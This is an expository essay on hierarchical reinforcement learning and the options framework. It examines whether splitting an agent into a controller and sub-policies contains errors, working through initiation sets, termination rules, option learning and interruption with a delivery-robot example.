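# Hierarchical reinforcement learning and the options framework as a way to delegate safely between sub-policies

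## Delegation inside a learning agent

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of methods for building agents that make decisions at several time scales. A high-level policy, the controller, selects one of several low-level sub-policies, which acts for a while and then returns control so the controller can select again. The usual formal account is the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) set out in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. Researchers developed these methods mainly to speed up learning, but they could also improve safety if an agent made of parts confines a mistake to the part where it began. The question here is whether dividing an agent this way does confine mistakes.

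### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. One step later, it receives a single number called the reward and enters a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. For example, a robot's position is not enough to define its state if its remaining battery charge affects whether it reaches the next room.

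Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything an agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, which usually includes a robot's own motors. A single machine can also contain more than one agent. One agent can make high-level decisions that form part of the state faced by a lower-level agent, which carries them out. Hierarchical reinforcement learning builds on this arrangement.

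The agent's objective is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. Under the Bellman equation, V(s) equals the expected value of r + γV(s′), where r is the next reward and s′ is the next state, so the values of neighbouring states depend on each other.

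Suppose a robot is three moves from a delivery point and γ is 0.9. Each move earns −1 except the last, which delivers the parcel and earns +10. If the policy is to drive straight there, the value is 10 one move away, −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 two moves away, and −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 three moves away.

If we add a ramp at the three-move mark, it puts the robot one move from the goal with probability 0.8, for the usual reward of −1. The robot falls with probability 0.2, which ends the run with a reward of −20. The action value of the ramp is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−20) = 2.4, well below 6.2, so an agent that maximises return avoids it. If the designer had scored a fall at 0, the ramp would be worth 6.4 and the agent would take it, because the designer's concern about falls affects the agent only through that reward.

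### A controller and its sub-policies

A delivery robot might work on one floor of an office building with several rooms, doors between them and a charger. Its primitive actions, the smallest it can take, are motor commands to its wheels and arm, say ten a second. A flat agent uses a single policy to choose these commands. A two-minute delivery takes 1,200 of them, and if the only reward comes when the parcel is delivered, the agent has to learn which commands helped earn it.

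The hierarchical version of the robot has three sub-policies. *Cross-room* drives the robot from anywhere in a room to a chosen doorway or desk. *Open-door* reaches for the handle, grips it and turns it. *Dock* lines the robot up with its charger and connects. Sutton and colleagues used door-opening and docking as examples, and noted that a docking policy need only cover states where the charger is in sight. An option is a sub-policy together with the states where it may start and a rule for when it stops.

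The controller chooses which sub-policy to run and issues no motor commands. It works from a coarse description that gives the robot's room, the parcel's destination and the remaining charge. A delivery through two doors then takes five decisions (cross-room, open-door, cross-room, open-door, cross-room), perhaps with a sixth to dock afterwards. A hand-off happens between consecutive decisions, when one sub-policy stops and the next starts from the state the first left behind. Open-door may finish with the door open and the arm still stretched towards the handle. Cross-room then has to start driving in that posture, even if it never trained with the arm out.

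Sub-policies often learn from their own rewards. Open-door might earn +1 whenever the door in front of the robot is open, regardless of what happens to the parcel. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns designers against rewarding subgoals, because a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. Many hierarchical methods deliberately reward subgoals despite this risk, and rely on the controller to choose subgoals that serve the real goal. Dayan and Hinton made this a principle in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, where a sub-manager earns its reward for completing the task its manager set, even when the manager was mistaken to set it. This lets the lower levels become competent before the top level has ever succeeded. It also makes open-door simple to specify and to test on its own, but open-door will open the door to a staircase as readily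 as any other.

### Why researchers wanted hierarchy

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, groups the hoped-for benefits of hierarchy by the problem each one addresses. The first is exploration, because an agent that commits to crossing a room reaches places that random motor commands would hardly ever reach. Dietterich's *The MAXQ Method for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* describes this as exploring in "big steps". Hierarchy also helps with credit assignment, since it is easier to work out which earlier decision caused an outcome when there are five candidates than when there are 1,200. Skills can be reused, so a robot that can open doors in one building has less to learn in the next. Planning improves because a model that predicts where each sub-policy will end needs fewer predictions to cover the same stretch of time,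 so it accumulates less error. The survey adds that people can follow steps such as "reach the stairs" more easily than a list of joint forces. This is relevant to human oversight, which Amodei and colleagues had already proposed as a use for hierarchy in 2016.

The main early formalisms were feudal reinforcement learning, in which managers set tasks for sub-managers; hierarchies of abstract machines, which are partly written programs whose remaining choices are learned; MAXQ, which splits the value function to match the division of the task into subtasks; and options.

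Some of the early speed-ups were large. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell tested abstract machines on a grid of about 3,600 states, with hallways, obstacles and a robot that slipped sideways on a fifth of its moves. The top-level machine chose a direction at each intersection, a middle level moved along the hallway, and a bottom level dealt with obstacles. The agent needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level of performance that took flat Q-learning 9,000,000. Parr and Russell acknowledged that the gain reflected the knowledge they had written into the machines. Dayan and Hinton's feudal system started with less of an advantage. In a 32-by-32 maze, it was slower than flat learning at first because it wasted moves on commands it could not yet carry out, but it later overtook flat learning.

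More recent evidence gives less support to the original motives for hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained a hierarchical agent for 40 billion steps on NetHack, a dungeon game in which a successful human run takes tens of thousands of turns. The agent ended up performing better than a flat one, but it learned more slowly over the first few billion steps. Changing the controller's discount factor, which sets how much it weighs later rewards, barely affected performance. They concluded that the gain probably came from better exploration and owed little to long-range reasoning. They also report that flat methods remain far more common for agents that learn online.

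Hierarchy can also limit how well an agent performs. Matthews and colleagues cite a theorem of Fruit and Lazaric that splits a hierarchical agent's total shortfall over some period, relative to the best possible policy, into two terms. The first is what the controller loses while it learns to choose among the sub-policies. The second is a further loss on every step for whatever the best use of those sub-policies still cannot achieve. Learning shrinks the first term but cannot remove the second while the sub-policies stay fixed. Klissarov and colleagues give an example that fits the delivery robot well. A ready-made door-opening skill spares the agent a hard piece of motor learning, but if a door sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle, the rigid skill may fail where a flexible low-level policy would have succeeded.

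### What containing an error would mean

The stuck door raises the safety question. Suppose open-door fails. Does the rest of the robot carry on sensibly, or does the failure spread?

Engineers who build systems of several AI agents already have words for this. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, write of "fault containment" and of a "blast radius", the area that one agent's faulty output affects before anyone detects it. They describe an awkward choice in existing systems. Cancelling only the faulty agent misses others that have already used its output, and halting everything throws away healthy work. A learning agent has one more route by which a fault can travel, because its components change in response to what happens. Error containment, as the term applies from here on, therefore has three tests:

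- Reach. The fault ends within a limited time and does limited damage while it lasts.
- Learning. Other components do not become worse by training on the experience that the fault produced.
- Attribution. Someone watching the agent can see that a fault occurred and tell which component caused it.

An agent can pass one of these and fail another, as reach shows in the jammed-door example. If open-door stops only when the door is open, it never stops, and the robot pushes on the handle until its battery dies. A thirty-second limit would end the pushing, but it would not straighten a bent handle, and the next sub-policy would still have to start with the robot wedged against the door. A time limit is therefore useful, but it only partly limits the damage.

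The learning test, which is easier to overlook, is whether the controller lowers its estimate only for that one door after the failure. If it instead lowers its estimate for open-door everywhere, or for the cross-room run that brought the robot there, one jammed door changes the robot's behaviour throughout the building. Drawing the controller and sub-policies as separate boxes in a diagram does little to prevent this. In the NetHack agent of Matthews and colleagues, they are separate outputs of one shared network, so training either can alter weights that the other depends on. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the learning algorithm, not any particular architecture, makes a system hierarchical, and they include even a single network whose sub-policies exist only implicitly in its weights. By that definition, an agent can be fully hierarchical without any internal separation between its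 controller and sub-policies.

Attribution is difficult even when a log shows which sub-policy was running at every moment, because the one running when a failure appears may not have caused it. If the arm fails to turn a door handle, cross-room may have parked the robot at an angle from which the arm could not turn it, or the controller may have picked a door that the building locks at night. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (2025) describes the same difficulty in cooperating multi-agent systems, where an error in the initial problem statement may surface only several steps later, after passing through several agents.

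All three tests also apply to the controller, which is probably the harder case. A defective sub-policy does harm only while it runs, and a controller with an alternative can learn to avoid it. Parr and Russell's wall-following routine, for example, could be trapped by concave obstacles, but the agent could also choose a slower routine that backed away and got around anything in that world. The agent has no comparable alternative to a defective controller, which can send one sub-policy after another to the wrong place even when each works exactly as its designer intended.

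A hierarchy might pass the three tests because each sub-policy can have a restricted set of starting states, a stopping rule, its own training task and a record of when it ran. But it might fail them because the sub-policies act in the same world, each starts from the state the last one left, and they always share a controller and may share weights.

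## Specifying a sub-policy

Before a controller hands over control, someone must specify where the sub-policy may run, what it does there and when it must stop. Sutton and colleagues define an option, written ⟨I, π, β⟩, that specifies all three. The initiation set I contains the states in which the controller may select the option. The policy π gives the probability of each primitive action in each state while the option runs. The termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops on reaching each state.

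### The terms of an option

The controller picks an option whose initiation set contains the current state. The robot takes an action drawn from the option's policy π and arrives in a new state. The option then either stops, with the probability β gives for that state, or continues with another action from π. Under call-and-return execution, the controller cannot choose again until the option stops.

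In Sutton and colleagues' docking example, I contains the states where the charger is within sight. β is 1 once the robot has docked and everywhere outside I. If someone pushes a trolley into the robot's view of its charger and blocks it, docking ends at the next step and the controller decides what to do. Similarly, an option for positioning a robot arm stops when the arm is close enough to its target, or when an unexpected event has taken it outside the states the option was written for. Sutton and colleagues think it natural to assume that an option can continue only in states where it could have started. π then needs to be defined only within I, and a designer who has tested docking throughout I has tested it everywhere it can act.

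This rule probably does more than any other part of the definition to contain errors, but it has two weaknesses. β takes effect on arrival in a state, so it ends docking after the step that left the permitted region but can't prevent that step. β also depends on what the state records. If the robot has no reading of the force on a door handle, it can't tell a jammed door from one that is about to open, and open-door keeps pushing.

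A time limit would end the push at the jammed door, but a Markov option cannot have one because its decisions depend only on the current state, and the robot's state at the handle may be identical after one second and after thirty. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow semi-Markov options, whose policy and termination condition may depend on everything that has happened since the option started, including the time elapsed. Klissarov and colleagues describe a substitute that needs no clock, in which the option stops with a constant probability of 1/H at every step, so that its expected duration is H steps. This is not equivalent to a time limit for safety, because it sets no maximum duration. At ten commands a second, a thirty-second limit is 300 steps. With a stopping probability of 1/300, the average push at a jammed door also lasts 300 steps, but about 37% of pushes last longer than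 thirty seconds and about 5% longer than ninety.

β also returns control without giving a reason. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), which uses options to describe robot skills, points out that a skill may stop because it succeeded, ran out of time or failed. The controller has to work out which from the state it gets back. In *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (2026), each skill's termination condition corresponds to a target such as a grasping or pouring pose, and reaching the target passes control to the next skill. A condition like that identifies success clearly, but a skill that never reaches its target needs some other way out.

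Anyone watching the robot needs to know both its state and which option is running. Sutton and colleagues note that an option for picking up an object and one for putting it down may pass through the same state but take different actions there. A fault would therefore be much harder to attribute if the log recorded states and actions but not the option's name.

### What the controller can predict

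A controller that chooses among options faces a different decision problem from a flat agent because its choices last for varying lengths of time. Sutton and colleagues prove that this problem is a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) if the set of options is fixed and each option runs until it terminates. An SMDP consists of states, actions, an expected discounted reward for each state and action, and a joint distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it. Here the states are those of the original MDP and the actions are the options. The MDP's dynamics, π and β determine the rewards and the distribution, because how an option unfolds depends on the state it started in and not on anything earlier.

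The theorem lets a controller use existing planning and learning methods for SMDPs, along with their convergence guarantees. But its conditions don't hold if open-door is still learning, because the results of choosing it change over time, and so does the problem the controller is trying to solve. Klissarov and colleagues add that the SMDP view relies on call-and-return, which interruption violates.

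To plan, the controller needs a model of each option. The model has a reward part and an end-state part, where k is the number of steps the option takes:

r(s, o) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ

p(s′ | s, o) = sum over k of γᵏ × (probability that o stops in s′ after k steps)

The Bellman equation then has the same shape as the one for primitive actions. If the controller always picks the best available option, the value of a state is

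V(s) = max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the states s′ in which the option might stop.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9. Open-door opens the door in three steps with probability 0.8, and otherwise times out after five, leaving the robot wedged against the shut door. The reward part is 0.8 × (−2.71) + 0.2 × (−4.10) = −2.99. The end-state part is 0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.58 for the open door and 0.2 × 0.9⁵ = 0.12 for the shut one. If standing at the open door is worth 10 and being wedged is worth 2, choosing open-door is worth −2.99 + 5.83 + 0.24 = 3.08.

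The end-state figures combine probability with delay. A door that was certain to open after five steps would score 0.59, almost the same as this one, which opens after three steps with probability 0.8. Combining them this way is correct for maximising discounted return, but a person inspecting the model could not tell a slow option from an unreliable one. The model also leaves out the states in between. An option that scrapes along the wall and one that keeps clear of it have the same model if they earn the same reward and stop in the same places at the same times.

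### Planning room by room

Sutton and colleagues illustrated planning with options in a grid of four rooms joined by hallway cells. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and otherwise in one of the other three. Reaching the goal earns +1, all other rewards are zero, and γ is 0.9. Each room has two hallway options, one for each hallway cell leading out of it, which makes eight in all. A hallway option follows a shortest path to its target cell. It can start anywhere in the room or in the room's other hallway cell, and it stops after any move that leaves the agent outside the room.

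The planner used value iteration, which starts with a guess at every state's value and repeatedly updates them all with the Bellman equation. With the goal in a hallway and only primitive actions available, accurate values spread outwards by one cell per iteration, and after two iterations most cells still had a value of zero. With the hallway options, every cell in the rooms next to the goal had an accurate value after one iteration, and every cell in the grid after two. Each iteration also took less computation, because the initiation sets left only two options to consider in each state, compared with four primitive actions, and each option had two likely end states, compared with four for each action.

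Hallway options suit a goal in a hallway, so Sutton and colleagues also tested a goal in the middle of a room. The hallway options alone could not solve that task, because they stop only at hallways. With primitive actions added, values spread cell by cell for two iterations until they reached a hallway, and then room by room. By the fourth iteration, the values were close to correct everywhere. But adding multi-step options can slow value iteration when the initial values are too optimistic, as in work by Hauskrecht and others that Sutton and colleagues cite.

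Plans of this kind have a guarantee called the value achievement property. If the option models are correct, an agent that follows the plan will, on average, receive the value the planner calculated. That value may be lower than the best that primitive actions allow, as with the goal in the middle of a room.

This is useful for safety because it removes one source of unpleasant surprises, but it requires the models to be correct, which is a demanding condition. Suppose the model of open-door leaves out jammed doors and predicts success in three steps every time. The planner then computes the option's value as −2.71 + 7.29 = 4.58 and chooses it over a detour worth 4, although its true value is 3.08. The error is entirely in the controller's model of the option, since the option's behavior hasn't changed.

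The property also does not generally extend to planners that merge several states into one, even when their models are correct. The delivery robot's controller, for example, works from a coarse description that omits whether the arm is stretched out. It therefore treats two states that differ only in this respect as the same, although cross-room may perform better from one than from the other.

### Other ways to write the specification

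*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) compares options with two alternatives. With options in their simplest form, the programmer supplies the complete policy for each subtask. With an abstract machine, the programmer writes part of a program and leaves some decisions to learning. With MAXQ, the programmer supplies a test for when the subtask is over and a reward that depends on how it ended, and the agent learns the policy. The three approaches differ in what they let a designer forbid.

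The abstract machines of Parr and Russell are programs with four kinds of internal state. An action state carries out a primitive action, a call state runs another machine as a subroutine, a choice state lets the agent learn what to do next, and a stop state returns control to the caller. Their simplest example is a machine that repeatedly chooses right or down, which excludes every policy that chooses up or left. A machine can also fix the order of behaviours. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, the agent must always carry an object to a door after picking it up, but it learns which object to pick up.

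Parr and Russell proved that their learning algorithm converges to the best policy the machine permits. The restriction also reduced computation when the agent already had a model of the environment. On their hallway grid, finding a good policy took 185 seconds with the machine and 4,544 without it, though building the restricted problem took another 866 seconds. But a machine restricts only the agent's choices, so the outcomes it was meant to exclude can still happen. Moves in that grid sometimes slip sideways, so a robot that chooses only right or down can still move up or left.

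An ordinary initiation set depends only on the current state, so it cannot fix the order in which options run. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Memoryless Options and Option-Observation Initiation Sets* (2017) makes each initiation set depend on both the agent's observation and the option that has just ended. In one example, two options use the same policy to drive away from a terminal, but only one of them may be followed by a return trip to it. The delivery robot's designer could forbid cross-room directly after open-door, so that an option for folding the arm has to run between them.

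MAXQ restricts a subtask by listing the actions and other subtasks it may use. In Dietterich's example, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid has to fetch and deliver a passenger. The navigation subtask may use only the four moves, so it cannot put the passenger down halfway, whatever it learns. A subtask may run only in states where its termination test is false, so one test defines both the initiation set and the termination condition. During execution, the agent keeps a stack of the subtasks in progress, so an observer can see the full chain of delegation behind each move.

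In MAXQ, the programmer has to guess how desirable each possible ending of a subtask is. If cross-room earns the same pseudo-reward at either of two doors, it may learn to leave by the nearer one even when the farther one would shorten the delivery. Dietterich calls the result recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best given the subtasks below it, although the agent as a whole could do better.

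A goal-conditioned policy takes its target as an input, so one policy can serve many subgoals. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the controller issues a new subgoal at fixed intervals, and the low-level policy earns a reward for reaching it. The subgoals come from a defined goal space. If a designer left a stairwell out of that space, the controller could not send a robot there, but the robot could still cross the stairwell on its way to another subgoal.

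Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, deal with this by giving the policy states to avoid as well as a state to reach. They treat avoidance as a hard constraint. From states where safety is achievable, the agent is trained to make progress without ever entering a forbidden state. From other states, it is trained to make the worst violation as small as possible. If a subgoal is unreachable, a timeout lets the agent switch to another. Specifying states to avoid can express much more than a list of permitted actions, since the forbidden states can change with every subgoal. It is also less certain, because the agent has to learn to avoid the stairwell, whereas the taxi's navigation subtask has no action for dropping off a passenger.

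### Learning where a sub-policy works

In the docking example a person writes the initiation set, but much of the later research omits it. Klissarov and colleagues report that methods often assume an option can start in any state. One reason is that a set has a sharp boundary, while the option-critic method, which learns options by making small adjustments that increase the return, needs quantities that change smoothly. Researchers who do learn initiation sets often want to save computation. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) justifies them as a way to consider fewer options in each state during planning.

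*Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2023) defines an option's initiation set as the states from which its probability of reaching its subgoal exceeds a chosen threshold. *LISPR* (2020) had also learned initiation sets from predictions of success. This is straightforward for a fixed policy, because the agent can run the option from many states, record which runs succeed and train a classifier on the results. If the policy is still being trained, the records go out of date. A state where open-door failed earlier keeps its failure label even though the option would now succeed there.

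The error also tends to persist, because once the classifier excludes a state, the agent no longer runs the option there. The option then gets no practice in that state, and the classifier gets no new evidence. Bagaria and colleagues call this pessimistic bias and warn that an agent may give up on its options and fall back on primitive actions. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) acknowledges a similar drawback. To learn which subgoals are reliable, its method counts every missed subgoal as a failure, and the agent can explore less as it learns to avoid regions where it has failed.

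Bagaria and colleagues replace the fixed labels with a value function that estimates the current policy's probability of success and is updated as the policy changes. It can also learn from part of a run, so a state in a failed attempt still gets credit if a successful attempt passed through it too. In another version, they keep the classifier but use the value function to reweight old results. If the estimated chance of success from a state has risen to 0.9, an old failure there gets a weight of only 0.1. To counter pessimism, they add a bonus for states where the option has rarely run or where its success rate is changing.

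The experiments compared these methods with an ordinary classifier on a version of the four rooms and on the first screen of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The ordinary classifier became less accurate over time because its sets stayed small as the options improved. The new methods produced larger, more accurate sets. Other experiments used simulated robot arms that had to learn a manipulation skill and good starting grasps for it at the same time. For opening a door, most grasps worked and even random selection was competitive. For a lever and a sliding mechanism, where few grasps worked, only the reweighted classifier consistently succeeded more than 50% of the time.

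Some of these choices are unsuitable if a designer wants the initiation set to restrict where an option can start. The set includes every state until the option has succeeded five times, so the agent is least restricted before there is much evidence that the option works. The bonus then admits states because the option's competence there is uncertain. Both choices make sense for learning in a simulator, but on a real robot they would permit the attempts that a cautious designer would want to supervise.

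If the estimated set is too large, the controller starts open-door where it will fail, and the damage depends on how soon β ends the attempt. If the set is too small, the controller loses a sub-policy that would have worked and may have to use a worse one. It could even reach a state where no option is available, so a designer should include at least one option that can start anywhere, such as stopping and calling for help. Even an accurate estimate covers only the chance of success, so a single threshold ignores how bad a failure would be. A 95% success rate may be acceptable if failure wastes ten seconds but unacceptable if it sends the robot down the stairs.

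*Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) replaces the initiation set with an interest function, which assigns each option a degree of interest in each state. The agent multiplies the controller's probability for each option by that option's interest and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the controller gives open-door and cross-room 0.5 each, and their interests are 0.1 and 0.9, the agent selects open-door 10% of the time. Training raises the interest of options that lead to high return, so interest measures how useful an option is for the current task, which may differ from how reliably it reaches its subgoal.

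In the four rooms, with a fixed controller that chose options uniformly at random, agents with interest functions reached the goal in roughly 100 fewer steps than option-critic agents. Their four options also specialised in different parts of the grid, unlike the option-critic's. In a maze test with 16 options, Khetarpal and colleagues allowed only options whose interest exceeded a threshold. Agents with fewer choices learned faster at first but ended with worse policies.

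An interest function is a weak way to forbid an option, because the sigmoid outputs used in these experiments can approach zero but never reach it. If open-door has an interest of 0.01, cross-room has an interest of 1 and the controller rates them equally, the agent will choose open-door about ten times in every 1,000 decisions. Further training can raise that figure if opening the forbidden door increases reward. An ordinary initiation set is an interest function that takes only the values 0 and 1, so a designer can multiply the learned interest by a handwritten set. Training can then change how often the agent chooses each permitted option, but it cannot bring back an excluded one.

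Some recent language-model agents have skills with the same three parts. *Skill-Pro* (2026) describes in plain language the situations where each skill should activate. An agent can misjudge whether a situation fits such a description. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) compared runs of the same tasks with and without skills. In most cases the skills did not change the outcome, but in a minority they helped or did harm, and the descriptions of skills that did harm could look just as relevant to the task as those of skills that helped.

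## Choosing a sub-policy and taking control back

When several options can start in the robot's current state, the controller has to choose one. It learns to choose by estimating an option value, Q(s, o), for each state and option. This is the expected return if option o runs from state s until it stops and the controller then goes on choosing as usual. The controller usually picks the option with the highest estimate. In the experiments of Sutton and colleagues, it chose at random one time in ten so that it kept gathering evidence about the alternatives.

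### Learning from completed runs

The simplest method, SMDP Q-learning, treats an option as a single indivisible action. The controller selects option o in state s and waits. The option stops k steps later in state s′, having earned a total discounted reward r on the way. The controller then makes one update:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

The maximum is over the options o′ available in s′, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

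In the earlier open-door example, the door opens after three steps 80% of the time, and otherwise the option times out after five. With γ at 0.9, the option's correct value is 3.08. The estimate starts at that value, and α is 0.1. If the door opens, the reward is −2.71 and the best option from the open doorway is worth 10, so the new evidence is −2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58. The estimate rises to 3.08 + 0.1 × (4.58 − 3.08) = 3.23. If the option times out on the next attempt, the reward is −4.10 and the robot is left wedged in a state worth 2. The new evidence is −4.10 + 0.59 × 2 = −2.91, and the estimate drops to 3.23 + 0.1 × (−2.91 − 3.23) = 2.62. The failure moves the estimate about four times as far as the success did, but successes are four times as common, so the estimate stays near 3.08 over many attempts.

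Sutton and colleagues note that these estimates converge to the best values the given options allow, under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning. Roughly, the agent must keep trying every option in every state while α shrinks at a suitable rate. In their four-room grid, agents with hallway options reached the goal much sooner than agents with only primitive actions, even in the first episode. With the goal in the middle of a room, agents with only hallway options reached it only by chance and did worst in the long run.

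The controller learns from a run only after the run ends. If open-door pushes at a jammed handle until the battery dies, only then does the controller make its first update from that attempt. The update uses only the total reward, the duration and the final state, so the controller can't learn from it at which point the attempt went wrong.

### Learning from every step

Intra-option Q-learning updates the estimates after every primitive action. It needs the value of arriving in a state s′ with option o still running:

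U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) max Q(s′, o′)

The option continues with probability 1 − β(s′), and otherwise the controller picks the best option available. The update is then

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γ U(s′, o) − Q(s, o) ]

The agent applies this update to every option that would have chosen the same action, including options it has never run. Suppose the robot is driving towards a doorway, and an option for driving to a desk would also have driven forward from here. Driving forward gives a reward of −1. In the new state, the desk option has a value of 5 and a stopping probability of 0.1, and the best available option has a value of 8. U is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.3, so the evidence is −1 + 0.9 × 5.3 = 3.77. If the desk option's estimate was 4.00, it falls to 3.98.

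Sutton and colleagues proved that this method converges to the correct values for every option, whichever options the agent runs while learning. The options must be Markov and have deterministic policies, and the agent must execute every action in every state infinitely often. In their four-rooms test, an agent that moved at random and never selected a hallway option still learned those options' values.

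*Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) removed the need for deterministic policies. Its method weights each option's update by the probability that the option would have taken the action, divided by the probability that the running option would take it. If open-door would have made a move with probability 0.2 and the running option made it with probability 0.8, the update for open-door is multiplied by 0.25. The paper developed this method for tasks that never end, where the agent maximises its average reward per step.

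This method reduces the number of runs the agent needs to evaluate a dangerous sub-policy, but the robot still has to experience the hazard, in a simulator if not in the building. To learn what an option would do at the top of the stairs, the robot has to take the same actions there under some other option. The convergence proof requires it to take every action there, including the ones that make it fall.

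The time limit recommended for open-door is also a problem here, because it makes the option semi-Markov. Sutton and colleagues point out that the agent must complete such an option before evaluating it. A designer can avoid this by adding the elapsed time to the state, but the agent then has many more states to learn about.

### Interrupting a running option

Most work with options uses call-and-return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) does too, and places a shield over the controller's choices. Klissarov and colleagues name commitment as the drawback of call-and-return, since the agent must wait for an option to finish even if new states show that it was a poor choice.

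Interruption lets the controller end an option before the option terminates on its own. At each step, the controller compares Q(s, o), the value of continuing with the current option, with V(s), the value of choosing again. V(s) is the average value of the available options, weighted by how likely the controller is to pick each one. If Q(s, o) is less than V(s), the controller ends the option and chooses again. This comparison requires good value estimates for states in the middle of an option's run. SMDP Q-learning updates only the states where options started, so Wan and colleagues use interruption with intra-option learning.

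Sutton, Singh and colleagues proved in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions* that interrupting in this way cannot reduce expected return. Their interruption theorem applies to any controller, given its correct option values. If the options also stop in some or all of the situations where continuing is worth less than choosing again, and the controller's choice probabilities stay the same, expected return is at least as high as before from every state. It is strictly higher from any state where the agent has some chance of reaching an interruption.

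To see why, suppose we change an agent so that it can interrupt the first option it runs but no later ones. The change has no effect on runs that never reach a point of interruption. In runs that do, the original and changed agents have the same experience up to that point. The original agent then continues with the option, for an expected return of Q(s, o), while the changed agent chooses again, for a larger expected return of V(s). Making the first option interruptible therefore cannot lower the expected return. The same reasoning applies to the second option and to each one after it.

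The theorem lets a cautious designer allow interruption only in states where the values are well known. It also covers semi-Markov options, so the controller can assign a lower value to another push at the door handle after thirty seconds than after one second.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the theorem on two tasks. In the first, an agent crossed an open area in steps of length 0.01, each with a reward of −1. Each of its seven options went straight to a landmark and could start only within a certain distance of it. When the agent ran every option to its end, its best route went from landmark to landmark and took 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turned towards the next landmark before reaching the current one and took 474 steps. The best route in primitive actions took 425 steps, so interruption removed 126 of the landmark route's 175 extra steps, with no further planning.

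The second task was to move a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option took it from 0 to 1, and the other took it to 2 from any position beyond 0.5. Each option ended only when the mass was almost exactly on target and almost motionless. Without interruption, the controller had to slow the mass nearly to a halt at 1 and then accelerate it again, so the journey took over 200 steps. With interruption, the controller switched to the second option while the mass was still moving, and the journey took 121 steps.

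The saving comes from changing the hand-off. Without interruption, the second option always starts from rest at position 1, so an engineer could test it thoroughly from there. With interruption, it starts at whatever position and speed the mass has when the controller switches. Its initiation set includes those states, but tests from rest would not cover them. The delivery robot has the same problem if the controller interrupts open-door while the gripper is still around the handle.

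Interruption matters more when the world changes during a run. *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) simulated a patrol in which a controller could continue a routine at one checkpoint or respond to an alarm at another. A controller that could interrupt at any moment resolved 90.9% of the alarms. One that had to wait for the current module to finish resolved 51.5%, because handling a checkpoint often took about as long as an alarm lasted. The paper then split the routine into phases and penalized the agent for interrupting it. In one version, a controller that learned when to interrupt resolved 62.8% of alarms, while one that waited for the end of each phase resolved 34.9%. The controller that learned when to interrupt also had a much higher return, despite the penalties.

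Checking less often is a compromise. Klissarov and colleagues describe agents that reconsider after a fixed number of steps. If a robot issues ten commands a second and checks every twenty steps, its controller can take up to two seconds to respond. Li and colleagues tested a similar compromise with a language-model assistant that received urgent emails while writing a long document. It missed the deadline for 53% of emails when it checked only between pieces of writing, 44% when it checked at fixed intervals, and 31% when each arrival could interrupt it.

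The controller can gain more if it also learns its choices with interruption in mind. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a small grid where each step earns −1 and calculated the expected return for each combination of training and execution:

| What the controller learned to expect | Options run to their end | Controller chooses again at every step |
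|---|---|---|
| Options run to their end | −12 | −11 |
| A new choice at every step | −14 | −8 |

Interruption alone saves one step, and training for it saves another three. The −14 shows the risk of turning interruption off after training to make an agent more predictable. That controller makes choices that are good only if it can revise them, so without interruption it does worse than one that never had the ability. Liu and Jing found similar gains in a four-room grid where moves sometimes slipped. With eight options, the average journey fell from 28.9 steps to 23.4 when the controller could choose again at every step, and to 16.8 when they also trained it for this.

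Liu and Jing also show that the guarantee can fail in deeper hierarchies. With one controller above a set of sub-policies, choosing again at every step is at least as good as waiting for the current sub-policy to finish, provided the controller's choices were optimal when it waited. With more levels, a sub-policy in the middle may pursue a different reward from the level above it. Liu and Jing give an example in which choosing again from the top then lowers the return.

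### Interruption as a safeguard

A controller that monitors each sub-policy and takes over when another would do better may not reliably contain errors, because the theorem is about expected return and the controller acts on its own estimates of that return. If it did contain them, it would help with the reach test in particular, since a faulty sub-policy would lose control as soon as its fault showed.

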